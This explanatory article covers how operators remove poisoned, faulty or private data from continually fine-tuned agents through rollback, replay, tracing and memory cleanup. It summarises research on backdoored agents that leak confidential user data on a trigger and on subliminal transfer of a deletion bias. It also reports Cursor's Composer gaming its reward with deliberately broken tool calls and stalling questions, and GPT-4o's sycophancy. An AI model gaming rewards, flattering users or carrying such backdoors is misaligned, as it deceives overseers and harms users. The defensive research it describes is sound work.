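# Removing Bad Training Data from Continually Fine-Tuned Agents: Checkpoint Rollback, Sharded Training and Approximate Unlearning

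## How an agent learns by repeated fine-tuning, and how bad data gets in

An AI agent is a model, today usually a large language model, that works on a task over many steps, such as reading a file, running a command and using the result to choose its next action. Most agents stop learning before anyone uses them, because developers freeze the model after training and then release it. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) say in *Position* that deployed reinforcement learning systems usually follow this pattern and are retrained only after their performance drops.

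Some developers keep training an agent after deploying it. They save records of what it did, fine-tune the model on them (continue its training on a smaller, more specific body of data), deploy the new version and repeat. What the agent learns is stored in the model's internal numbers, which makes it harder to correct than an agent that improves by keeping notes or revising its own instructions. *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, a Gradient Flow newsletter article, describes changes to notes and instructions as comparatively easy to inspect and reverse. If some of the training records later turn out to be wrong, private or planted by an attacker, deleting them does not change the model. Machine unlearning is the removal of their influence from the model. Researchers have studied it mostly in language models, image classifiers and federated learning (where many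 devices train one shared model without pooling their data), and much less in deployed agents.

### The loop

A shop might use an agent to handle refund requests. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, grants or refuses the refund, and writes a reply. The surrounding software logs each task attempt as an episode, which records the agent's actions, what it observed after each one, and any score. Episodes are also called traces, trajectories or rollouts.

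A person, an automatic test or a second model then scores each episode. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built an open-source framework that uses a second model. This model rates each of the agent's actions as good, bad or neutral several times, based on what followed it, such as an annoyed reply or an error message, and the majority rating becomes the reward. They tested their personal agents on simulated users, so the results are better evidence that the design works than of how a product would perform. Filters also drop episodes that no longer fit. According to The Decoder's *MetaClaw framework trains AI agents while you're in meetings*, the research framework MetaClaw trains an agent while its user is in meetings or asleep, and discards episodes from before a change in the agent's instructions. Otherwise, training would penalise mistakes that the new instructions had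 already fixed.

The operator then trains the model on a batch of the surviving episodes. Each such round of training is called an update. Supervised fine-tuning makes the actions in the chosen episodes more probable, while reinforcement learning makes actions more or less probable according to their reward. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain et al., 2025), a post from the code-editor company Cursor, gives an example in which a model should offer a code suggestion only when the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. The model receives a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward of a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which is positive exactly when p is above 0.25.

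Finally, the operator tests and deploys the new version, which collects the next batch. These stages can overlap. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a training system for such loops, in which agents can keep generating episodes while the trainer works on earlier ones. Operators therefore need good logs if they later want to know which version of the model produced which episode.

### What an update changes

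A neural network computes its output from a long list of numbers called weights, billions of them in a language model. Training adjusts the weights in small steps. For each batch, the training software calculates the gradient, which gives for every weight the direction and rate at which the error (the loss) would rise, and moves the weights a little the other way:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · g(θₜ, Bₜ)

Here θₜ is the set of all weights at step t, Bₜ is the batch, g is the gradient and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The gradient depends on both the batch and the current weights, and most of the difficulty of unlearning comes from its dependence on the current weights.

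Adam, a very common optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into steps), keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. It steps along the first average and uses the second to scale the step. To continue a training run exactly as it would have gone, an operator needs the weights, these averages, and smaller items such as the position in the learning-rate schedule and the state of the random number generator. Together, these make up the training state. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one point in training, and it may or may not include the rest of the training state.

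Many operators freeze the base model's weights and train an adapter, a small set of added weights. The best-known type is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 LoRA adapter for it has 2 × 4,096 × 16, or about 131,000. That is under 1% of the size, so storing many old adapters takes little space. Removing an adapter restores the base model exactly, but also discards everything good the adapter had learned.

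### Systems that learn this way

Cursor's Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next edit, is the clearest commercial example. It handled over 400 million requests a day in September 2025 and learned from which suggestions people accepted and rejected. Each cycle of deploying a checkpoint and collecting data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. Speed matters because the standard formula for a reinforcement learning gradient holds only if the actions came from the model now in training, so the old data is slightly out of date after every update. Jain reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

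In March 2026 Cursor described a similar loop for Composer, its coding agent, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues). Each cycle gathers billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from real sessions, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the weights, runs a set of tests and deploys the result, as often as every five hours. By Cursor's own figures, edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% in a live comparison on Composer 1.5. At one cycle every five hours, a fault that nobody notices for a week could have about thirty later checkpoints built on it.

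SEAL, a research system from MIT, updates on a much smaller scale. When it receives a new passage, the model writes its own training material, such as a list of the passage's implications, and trains a LoRA adapter on it. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) found that after this training the model correctly answered 47.0% of questions about a passage without seeing it, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. When they updated the model on a series of passages, one at a time, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell. Good updates can evidently damage earlier learning too, which makes it hard to tell later how much of an agent's decline is due to bad data.

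Newer cases come from robotics. *Learning while Deploying* (2026) describes 16 two-armed robots that share one model. Training uses the robots' own attempts and human operators' corrections, and the improved model goes back to the whole fleet. The model reached an average success rate of 95% over eight tasks, including grocery restocking. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) uses this approach to train with fleets of up to 96 robots. Because the robots share a model, one robot's bad episode can affect how all the others behave.

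How long a bad episode stays in use depends on the sampling rule. *Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026) describes a competition entry for folding clothes, trained mainly in simulation. Its trainer published a checkpoint about every 500 steps for the data-collecting machines to use. Older batches stayed in the mix, but their share of the sampling shrank by 2% per iteration, so a batch still had half its original share after about 34 iterations. A bad episode in such a loop contributes to many gradient steps across many checkpoints.

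### What can be wrong with the data

Honest errors are probably the most common problem. The refund agent misreads a date, nobody corrects it, and the wrong decision goes into training as correct. Atreja, White and colleagues (2026), in *Pioneer Agent*, simulated this with an 8-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems. The logs contained questions damaged by, for example, swapped numbers or false premises, along with some outright attacks. About 30% of the noisy failures got no human correction, so the model trained on its own mistakes. Retraining on everything cut accuracy from 71.6% to 62.6% at the first noisy stage, where 15% of examples were harmful. Raising that rate to 25% and then 40% did not reduce accuracy further (63.3% and 64.7%). The logs are synthetic, and the company that made the benchmark also made the filtering agent that wins on it, so the direction of the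 effect is more reliable than its size.

A faulty reward can give the wrong scores to accurate episodes. Cursor's training pipeline at first discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer therefore learned to emit a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail, because the pipeline then dropped the example and no penalty followed. In another case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Jackson and colleagues describe fixing both problems by changing how the system scored later examples. The broken-call problem is hard to fix by unlearning because the harm came from missing examples, so there was no bad episode to delete. To undo the damage, an operator would have to go back and retrain with corrected scores.

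Private or unlicensed material is a different kind of bad data because the agent may behave well after training on it. A support episode may include a customer's address, or a coding episode may include source code that the operator had no right to train on. The agent may even have learned something useful from such material. The operator aims to remove its influence whether or not performance improves, and may have to show someone outside the company that the removal worked.

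Deliberately poisoned data is the hardest bad data to find. An attacker plants examples that teach the agent to behave normally until a chosen trigger appears and then do something harmful, which is called a backdoor. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) corrupted as little as 2% of the traces used to fine-tune web-browsing and tool-using agents. When the trigger was present, the agents leaked confidential user information over 80% of the time. They often performed as well as before or better on ordinary tasks, and two screening models and a defence that examines weights failed to detect the attack.

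The attack also worked when the corruption came through the websites and tools the agent used while producing its training data, and when the developer fine-tuned an already backdoored base model on clean data. In the second case, all of the developer's checkpoints contain the backdoor, so rolling back to an earlier one does not remove it. These experiments used models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and fixed collections of traces, so the effect of the same poison after dozens of further updates in a live loop can only be inferred.

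### Why one example cannot simply be subtracted

Reversing the step that a bad example caused does not repair the model, even if the operator has logged every gradient. A model with a single weight is enough to show why.

Suppose the weight starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and the gradient for each example is the weight minus that example's target. Each step then moves the weight halfway to the target. A bad example with target 10 moves the weight to 5, and two good examples with target 2 then bring it down to 3.5 and 2.75. Without the bad example, the two good ones would have taken the weight from 0 to 1 and then to 1.5. Subtracting the bad example's step of 5 from the final weight gives 2.75 − 5 = −2.25, which is further from 1.5 than 2.75 was. The good examples lowered the weight only because the bad example had pushed it above 2, and the subtraction removes that push but keeps the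 downward steps that followed.

The same thing happens in a real network, where every later gradient starts from weights that the bad example has already changed. Write Δₜ for the difference at step t between the actual weights and those of a run without the bad example. For small differences under the plain update rule above,

Δₜ₊₁ ≈ (I − ηHₜ) · Δₜ

where I is the identity matrix and Hₜ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. In the one-weight example H is always 1, so each good step halves the difference: 5, then 2.5, then 1.25. In a network with 8 billion weights, H has 8 billion rows and as many columns, and it changes at every step. The influence can shrink, grow or spread to weights that the bad example never moved directly. Nobody can store those matrices, and the approximation itself fails once the difference is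 large.

The optimizer's running averages also preserve some of a bad example's influence. With Adam's usual settings, about 35% of a gradient's original contribution to the average of gradients remains after 10 steps, and about 37% of its contribution to the average of squared gradients remains after 1,000. Loading clean old weights while keeping the current averages would therefore let the bad example continue to affect new steps. In an agent, the training batches change too, because a model trained on bad data acts differently and so collects different episodes, known as derived data.

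Atreja and colleagues start every training run from the base model, so updates don't accumulate. Their system can remove an example by dropping it from the dataset and training again. This is practical because their models are small, their datasets have at most a few thousand examples, and training takes at most half an hour. Retraining from the base model would take far more compute in a loop that takes in billions of tokens every five hours.

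### What successful removal means

Unlearning researchers judge their methods against a clean run of this sort. The forget set is the training examples identified as bad, and the retain set is all the others. The retrained reference is the model that training on the retain set alone would have produced. Random seeds and data order also affect training, so two such runs give slightly different models, and strictly speaking the reference is a range of possible models. Unlearning aims to produce a model that could plausibly have come from that range. Such a model may still make mistakes, including the one that prompted the removal if the retain set also teaches it.

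Operators have three main remedies. Rollback and replay restores a checkpoint from before the first bad example entered training, then reruns the later updates without the forget set. Sharded training divides the data in advance among separately trained components, so only the component that received the bad example needs retraining. Approximate unlearning adjusts the current weights to approximate the retrained reference without retraining.

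## How far the contamination reaches

An operator who discovers bad data has to work out how much of the agent's history it has affected. The first bad example may have entered training long before anyone noticed a problem. The contaminated agent has kept collecting episodes since then, and later updates have trained on those episodes. The bad data may also remain in the agent's notes or memory, where the next update can train on it again.

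### Back to the first bad update

The amount of work needed for rollback and replay depends on how early in training the first bad example appears. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) calculates how early that is likely to be.

Suppose training goes through T examples once, in order, and m of them are bad and sit at random positions. The T − m good examples then fall into m + 1 gaps: one before the first bad example, one after the last, and the others in between. Because the positions are random, all the gaps have the same average size, (T − m)/(m + 1). The first bad example comes right after the first gap, so its expected position is

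(T − m)/(m + 1) + 1 = (T + 1)/(m + 1)

If K is the position of the first bad example, the operator has to rerun T − K + 1 of the T positions. Putting in the expected value of K gives an average share of

m(T + 1) / (T(m + 1)) ≈ m/(m + 1)

Even with a checkpoint from immediately before the first bad example, an operator who rolls back may have to rerun most of the training. If bad examples are spread at random through the run, the operator has to rerun about 50% of it on average for one bad example, 95.2% for 20 and 99.5% for 203. With 20 bad examples, the chance that the whole first half of the run is clean is about one in a million.

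Removing a burst of bad examples takes much less retraining when the burst comes late in the run. X fine-tuned a language model with 160 million parameters on 20,256 examples, saving a checkpoint every 250 steps. When 203 bad examples were all late in the run, replay could start from step 750 of 1,266 and covered 40.8% of the steps. When the same number were in the middle, replay covered 80.3%. When 1,013 bad examples (5%) were at random positions, replay had to start from the beginning. In a model with 2.8 billion parameters, a random 5% first affected training at step 2, and the rerun took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run.

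The cause determines which pattern applies. If the refund agent has misread a certain date format now and then since launch, the bad episodes are scattered and the formula is a fair guide. One customer's private data may be scattered too, if the customer writes in every few weeks. A faulty reward rule produces a burst with a known start if it went live on a particular day, and so does a website that an attacker altered on a particular day. Replay has to go back only to the start of the burst, however many bad episodes it contains.

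The formula assumes that training uses each example once. If a run makes several passes over a fixed dataset, every example appears in the first pass, so with five passes even one bad example contaminates at least 80% of the run. The formula also assumes that the operator has found all the bad examples. An operator who has found a random half of them has a 50% chance of having missed the earliest one, and may then restore a checkpoint that is already contaminated.

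### Forward into the agent's later episodes

After a rollback, the operator still has the episodes that the agent collected while it was contaminated. Training on this derived data could reintroduce the fault. Some of it is visibly wrong. If the refund agent learned to grant refunds after the deadline, its later logs contain late refunds, which a script can find by comparing two dates. It is harder to decide what to do with an episode in which the same agent looked up a delivery address and did nothing wrong. Most of the evidence on whether such an episode can carry the fault comes from experiments in which one language model trains on another's output.

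In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that harmless-looking output can carry a trait from one model to another, which they called subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They gave a "teacher" model standing instructions that it loved a certain animal, then had it continue thousands of lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything other than correctly formatted numbers. They then trained a "student", which began as a copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers and asked it to name its favourite animal. For several animals, the student chose the teacher's favourite more often than a control student whose teacher had no such instructions.

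The size of the effect varied widely by trait and model. When van der Weijden and colleagues tested preferences for politicians in Qwen2.5-7B, the control student mentioned Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, compared with about 78% for the student of a Trump-loving teacher. For elephants, dogs and tigers, the preference moved the wrong way, and another model, Ministral, showed almost no effect for any trait. A simple classifier could barely tell the teacher's number lists from the control's, scoring 0.53 where guessing would score 0.5.

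Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student came from the same base model. According to *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), they explain that a student with the same starting weights as the teacher moves towards the teacher's weights when it learns to imitate the teacher's output, even if that output has nothing to do with the trait. Tang and colleagues tested small models and found that a shared base model is not strictly required. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the two differed in both starting weights and the order of their original training data, 19% did, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

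This disagreement matters little for an agent in a training loop. The contaminated agent and the restored checkpoint are two stages of the same model, so replaying derived data after a rollback automatically meets the condition.

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) report the experiment closest to an agent's training loop. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 150 tasks in which deleting a file or account was the right answer, which made it prone to deleting things. This model, the teacher, then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks such as listing directories or producing reports. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched any of 25 patterns such as "delet", "remov" or "wipe". They trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining plans, then tested it on 100 ambiguous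 tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could either delete or do something reversible.

The biased student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. Part of this increase came from the teacher's short plans, which went straight to one action. A student that copies this habit will sometimes delete first even if it has no bias toward deletion. To measure this effect, Dang and colleagues trained another teacher on the same tasks with reversible tools in place of destructive ones. Its student, the control, chose a destructive action first in 6.9% of trials. They also ran a version in which the agent could look things up before acting and its actions took effect. In that version, 33.9% of the biased student's episodes ended with something irreversibly destroyed, compared with 11.2% for the control student and 6.4% for the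 original model.

A second language model checked every remaining plan for any hint of deletion, but this did not help. It flagged one plan in 1,200, and students trained on the rest were as destructive as before. The first filter may itself have left a pattern. It removed between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's plans, including every plan for some prompts, so the set of remaining tasks could carry information that no single plan contains. But students of larger Qwen models, where the filter kept most of the data, also became more destructive (33.1% compared with 3.8% at 14 billion parameters). Dang and colleagues could not find what carries the bias.

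These results show that a filter can fail, but they are a poor guide to how often it will. The 35.5% is the average of three training runs that gave 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. The teacher was far more biased than most contaminated agents would be, because its developers had trained it only on deletion. An agent that picked up a mild fault from a few bad episodes among thousands would probably pass on less of it.

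Faults that appear only under certain conditions seem to transfer less easily. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a female name, then trained students only on number lists from that teacher. The students answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with female names and to none of the others. They had trained on the probabilities the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next tokens, which hold much more information than the one token it chose. An ordinary agent update trains on the chosen actions. When the students trained only on the chosen tokens, the transfer needed 4.5 million number lists instead of 90,000 and peaked at 17.0%. Dang and colleagues had a teacher that deleted things only after a trigger phrase, and its students did not inherit the behavior, although the teacher had learned the rule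 only weakly.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the effect is fragile. In its experiments, the effect disappeared when all the weights were trained instead of a LoRA adapter, and mostly disappeared when the system prompt (the standing instructions) differed between training and testing. With a rank-32 adapter, the student of a teacher model that favored wolves named wolves in 50.4% of answers under the system prompt it had trained with and in 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with a usual rate of 8.9%. Tang and colleagues, however, found transfer in a 160-million-parameter model after training all its weights. An agent's operator also can't count on a change of prompt to weaken the effect, because a deployed agent usually keeps the system prompt it was trained with.

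### When filtering is enough

An operator can safely keep some episodes after removing the forget set. Episodes from before the first bad update are safe because a clean agent produced them. Episodes in which a person or an unrelated model wrote the actions are also fairly safe, at least from subliminal transfer. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Nemotron model on a Qwen model's answers and found no transfer of the skill they were testing, which was counting letters. The Nemotron model's accuracy was 9.8% before training and 9.5% after. Tang and colleagues did find some transfer between unrelated models, but the effects were mostly small.

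Filtering the episodes that the contaminated agent produced itself is reasonable when the fault is a specific wrong fact or decision that shows up in the log, such as a late refund. If the fault is a general tendency, such as deleting too readily, a filter is a poor choice because the operator does not know what to look for in the harmless episodes.

Rewriting the data may work where filtering does not. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier findings that shuffling the numbers in a list, or paraphrasing text, destroys the signal. An operator can't shuffle an agent's commands, since their order matters, but can often keep the task, discard the agent's actions and have the restored checkpoint attempt the task again to produce a new episode. This works well for coding tasks with automatic tests but less well for conversations, because the customer's second message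 was a reply to something the old agent wrote.

An operator checking the data may be able to find traces of a trait even when a simple classifier finds nothing. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), a method called SALVE approximately recovered the teacher's hidden instructions from its number lists, even from lists that had hardly changed the student. However, these teachers got their traits from a prompt, not from bad training data.

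A filter that catches only some of the poison could make the agent worse if it reduces heavy poisoning to moderate poisoning. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that mixing clean examples into poisoned ones can strengthen a backdoor. In one experiment, the attacker's goal was to make a small image classifier read digits with a white patch as a 7. When trained only on poisoned data, the classifier did this for just 9.8% of patched digits, and it learned the backdoor only when clean digits were added. A language model misbehaved most in the presence of the trigger when the poisoned share of its training data was intermediate. Partial filtering is less of a worry when the poisoned share was small from the start.

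Dang and colleagues conclude that developers should test how a student behaves on ambiguous tasks rather than rely on reading its training data. An operator could do this before a full replay by training one small adapter on the filtered episodes and another on episodes from a clean version, then comparing how the two behave on such tasks.

### Into memory and back into training

Many agents also keep a memory outside their weights. They write notes and summaries during a task, and the surrounding software later adds the relevant ones to the prompt. Suppose an attacker gets the refund agent to save a note that customers of a certain partner shop need no receipt. The operator finds the episode, removes it from the training data and repairs the weights. But the note is still in memory, so the next time such a customer writes, the agent reads it and grants the refund. The new episode goes into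 the next training batch, and the update trains the rule back into the weights.

Wang, Wang and colleagues call this backflow in *Agentic Unlearning* (2026). It can also happen in the other direction. If the operator deletes the note but leaves the weights alone, the agent may repeat the rule from its weights and save it as a new note. Their method cleans the memory before adjusting the weights, so that the adjustment doesn't draw on the deleted material.

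The method cleans the memory using a graph that records which stored items came from which. When an operator deletes a note, the software immediately blocks it from retrieval, then follows the graph to the summaries and other items derived from it. It removes those that rest only on the deleted note and keeps any that have other sources. To clean the weights, the method pushes the model's answers on the forget set towards those of a randomly initialised model while continuing to train it on the retain set.

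Wang and colleagues tested this on a medical model with 8 billion parameters and a memory of 2,000 entries. They asked it to forget 100 exam questions and measured how well an attacker could tell from the model's outputs which questions it had trained on. A score of 0.5 means the attacker is guessing.

| What the operator cleans | Accuracy on forgotten questions | Accuracy on new questions | Attacker's score |
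|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.3% | 91.0% | 0.637 |
| Memory only | 85.7% | 88.3% | 0.621 |
| Weights only | 74.3% | 91.0% | 0.583 |
| Both | 73.0% | 92.5% | 0.552 |

Cleaning both the weights and the memory worked best, though most of the gain came from the weights. A model that had never seen the 100 questions would presumably score around 90% on them, as it would on other new questions, so a score of 73% looks more like suppression than like the behavior of a model retrained without them. The main experiments also don't retrain the model on a memory that still holds the deleted item. Backflow into the weights through such retraining is a sound inference from how the loop works, but these experiments don't measure how fast it happens.

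Uyar, in *Selective Revocation and Replay*, studied only the memory side. In his system, every stored item records the items it came from, so once someone names the bad source, the software can find everything derived from it. It withdraws those items and repeats only the steps that wrote them, without the bad source. In one test, an agent read a poisoned travel document and saved two notes. One told it to consult a restricted file about reimbursements, and the other was a correct fact about a contractor's meal allowance. The software withdrew four items and repeated two writing steps, which restored the correct fact but not the instruction.

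In eight such task sequences, the attack always succeeded if nobody repaired the memory. Deleting the bad source or wiping the memory stopped the attack but also lost everything useful. Restoring an earlier state and repeating all later steps stopped it and preserved 75% of the useful memory, but took 17 extra model calls. Selective repair achieved the same with 9 calls. When the agent kept one running summary instead of separate notes, selective repair no longer worked, and the software had to go back and repeat everything, again with 17 calls. These were small, scripted tests, and Uyar gave the system the bad source at the start.

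The method's failure on running summaries helps explain why nobody can apply it to weights. Separate notes each have a few parents, but a running summary mixes everything the agent has read. Weights mix it even more thoroughly, because each update starts from the result of the previous one. In the same graph for a trained agent, every checkpoint after the first bad update is a descendant of that update, and so is every episode collected with those checkpoints.

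Within a single session, the amount of work to redo also depends on when the bad data first had an effect. *Forgetting Without Restarting (2026)* studies agents that have to forget something mid-task, after it has entered their summaries, plans and cached computations. If the bad item first had an effect at step τ of a session with T steps, the agent has to redo T − τ + 1 steps. The paper proves that no method can redo fewer under its definition of exact removal.

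*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that published systems are increasingly able to detect corrupt memory but much less often able to undo its effects.

### Finding the first bad update

The best way to find the first bad update is to check a log of which examples went into each update. Given a bad episode's identifier, the operator finds the earliest batch that contained it. Such logs are small. In X's experiment with the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the record of every batch took 4.1 megabytes, or 0.037% of the size of one checkpoint. For an agent, the log should also record which version of the model collected each episode and which memory items the model had read, because without these the operator can't identify derived data or backflow. The log remains after the data is deleted, so identifiers should not be names or account numbers. X suggests coded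 markers that only the operator can link to a person.

A log helps only if the operator knows which episodes are bad, and often the operator knows only that the agent now misbehaves. If checkpoints were saved, bisection can narrow down when the misbehavior started. The operator tests the checkpoint halfway through the history. If it misbehaves, the search continues in the earlier half, and otherwise in the later half. Each test halves the range, so searching n updates takes about log₂ n tests. An agent updated every five hours goes through 1,752 updates in a year, and 11 tests are enough to search them.

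Each test may take many attempts because agents do not act the same way every time. If a contaminated checkpoint shows the fault in 2% of attempts, an operator needs about 150 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Eleven tests would take about 1,650 attempts, which is far less compute than retraining.

The more serious problem is that bisection finds the first update at which the fault is visible, and the first bad example may have come much earlier. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiment with chosen tokens, the student gave its first French answer to a prompt with a female name only after about 3.4 million training examples. Bisecting that run would have placed the first bad example millions of examples too late. The rate of the fault also fluctuated, falling from 17.0% at one checkpoint to 8.5% two checkpoints later. Bisection relies on a fault persisting once it has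 appeared, and a single misleading test sends the rest of the search into the wrong half.

Bisection can't find backdoors like those Boisvert and colleagues planted if the operator doesn't know the trigger, because every checkpoint passes the test. Private data causes no misbehaviour, so the operator can only find it through the log. When bisection identifies a checkpoint, the operator should treat it as the latest point at which the contamination could have started and search the log backwards from there.

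Influence-based tracing starts from a specific failure and asks which training examples made it more likely. It follows from the update rule. Write f for the failure, for instance the log of a wrongly deleted file, and e for a training example. One training step on e changes the model's loss on f by approximately

−η · g(θₜ, e) · g(θₜ, f)

where the dot between the two gradients means multiplying them weight by weight and adding up the results. If the two gradients point the same way, training on e made the model more likely to repeat f. Adding up η · g(θₜ, e) · g(θₜ, f) over all the steps that used e gives a score, and the examples with the highest scores are the suspects. In practice the operator has only some of the checkpoints and uses the nearest one for each step.

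The one-weight model from earlier illustrates this, with an output of 10 as the failure. The weight starts at 0, where the bad example and the failure both have a gradient of −10, so the bad example scores 0.5 × 100 = 50. The weight is 5 when the first good example arrives. The good example's gradient is then 3 and the failure's is −5, so the good example scores 0.5 × −15 = −7.5, far below the bad example's 50.

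In a real network the scores are less accurate, because the approximation holds only for small steps. They also take a lot of compute, since the operator has to compute a gradient for every candidate example at several checkpoints. Tracing the source is also harder for an agent. If the refund agent learned to grant late refunds from one bad batch and then granted hundreds more, those later episodes will score highly too, because they push the model in the same direction. The score measures only each episode's direct effect, so the original batch's score leaves out the effect of the episodes it led to. An operator should therefore look for the earliest high-scoring episode, check in the log which version of the agent collected it, and keep going back until the version that collected it was clean.

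## Restoring an earlier checkpoint and retraining

Once an operator knows which update first used bad data, the most direct remedy is rollback and replay, which means restoring the checkpoint from before that update and retraining without the bad data. The operator can also restore the checkpoint without retraining, but this plain rollback discards everything the agent has learned since, whereas replay recovers much of the good learning.

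In the one-weight model, plain rollback undoes the bad example and returns the weight to 0. Replay then trains on the two good examples, which brings the weight to the correct value of 1.5.

### The procedure

Suppose the refund agent gets an update every night, and the operator saves a checkpoint after every seventh update. After update 60, someone notices that a new reward rule has been scoring late refunds as correct. The repair could go like this:

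1. Pause the updates, so that the agent stops training on its own faulty episodes.
2. Search the log for the first update that used the faulty scores. Here it is update 41.
3. Load the last checkpoint from before that update, which is the one saved after update 35. Load the whole training state, including the optimizer's running averages. An older checkpoint can also serve customers while the repair goes on.
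4. Remove the forget set from the training logs, and decide what to do with the derived data. Clean the agent's memory too, or the fault may come back through it.
5. Rerun updates 36 to 60. The first five used only good data, so they repeat unchanged.
6. Test the result for the original fault and for the skills the agent had before.
7. Deploy it, and withdraw the checkpoints saved after updates 42, 49 and 56, which all contain the fault. The replay saves clean ones in their place.

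A plain rollback restores the old checkpoint without retraining, so the refund agent loses 25 nights of learning, including five with no bad data. An operator can instead put the old checkpoint into service at once and run the replay in the background. The replay doesn't have to wait for new customers to write in, because the episodes are already in the log.

Replay can also correct data instead of deleting it. The refund agent's episodes are accurate records with wrong scores, so the operator can keep them and rescore them under a corrected rule. Replay could restore the broken tool calls that Cursor's pipeline discarded, if the raw logs still contained them.

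### Rollback in a deployed product

OpenAI did a plain rollback in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. GPT-4o is a chatbot model, not an agent trained every few hours, but the decisions were similar.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company had decided the model's behavior was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old version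 first and paying users were due to get it later on Tuesday.

The rollback removed the whole update, including intended improvements to the model's use of feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A fault like this is hard to repair by replay because there is no bad batch to leave out. The operator would have to rerun the update with different combinations of changes, and even four changes allow 16.

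In its first post on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it was testing new fixes and changing how it used feedback to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the later post, it also described changes to its launch reviews, including tests for sycophancy and a rule that behavior problems can block a launch. Neither post describes rerunning the withdrawn update without the new reward. The case is therefore good evidence that a company can undo an update within a day of deciding to, but no evidence about replay.

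It also shows how the testing step can fail. The update had passed OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. An operator whose tests missed a fault needs a new test, built from examples of that fault, before approving the repaired model.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in which the company chose other remedies. Its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, and use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI eventually traced this to a reward for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, the reward tended to give higher scores to answers with creature words than to other answers to the same problem.

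Responses with the Nerdy prompt made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. During training, however, the habit of mentioning goblins grew by nearly the same proportion in answers without that prompt. Some of the models' answers then went into later fine-tuning data, which reinforced the habit. Deleting only the Nerdy examples would therefore have left data derived from them in the training set.

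OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out training data containing creature words. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so the company added an instruction to that model's prompt in Codex, its coding agent. The post reports no rollback. A prompt instruction was probably the sensible choice for a harmless habit that had spread across several generations of models. But it leaves the weights unchanged, and OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction and lets the goblin references return, so an operator dealing with private data or a backdoor could not accept this fix.

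### Exact replay

A replay can reproduce training bit for bit if the operator prepared for it in advance. X built and tested a system that logs everything that affects training during the original run, then follows the log during the replay.

Graphics processors (GPUs) often can't hold a whole batch, so trainers split each batch into microbatches, add up their gradients and then take one step. For each microbatch, X's system writes a 32-byte record containing the seed for the random number generators, the learning rate, the step number, a marker for the last microbatch before a step, and values for detecting errors. A separate file lists the example identifiers in order. Neither file contains training text.

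To remove examples, the operator makes a copy of the training data without them. The software then loads the latest checkpoint from before the first deleted example and works through the log. For each microbatch, it sets the recorded seed and learning rate and fetches the examples in the recorded order. When it reaches a deleted example's identifier, it inserts a dummy sequence with a loss weight of zero. The dummy adds nothing to the gradient but fills the deleted example's slot, so the other examples keep their original positions.

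This works only if the trainer sums the losses in a batch. Many trainers average them instead, which gives each example in a batch of four a weight of one quarter. If one example is removed and the trainer averages over the other three, each of their weights rises to one third. X's system sums the losses to avoid this.

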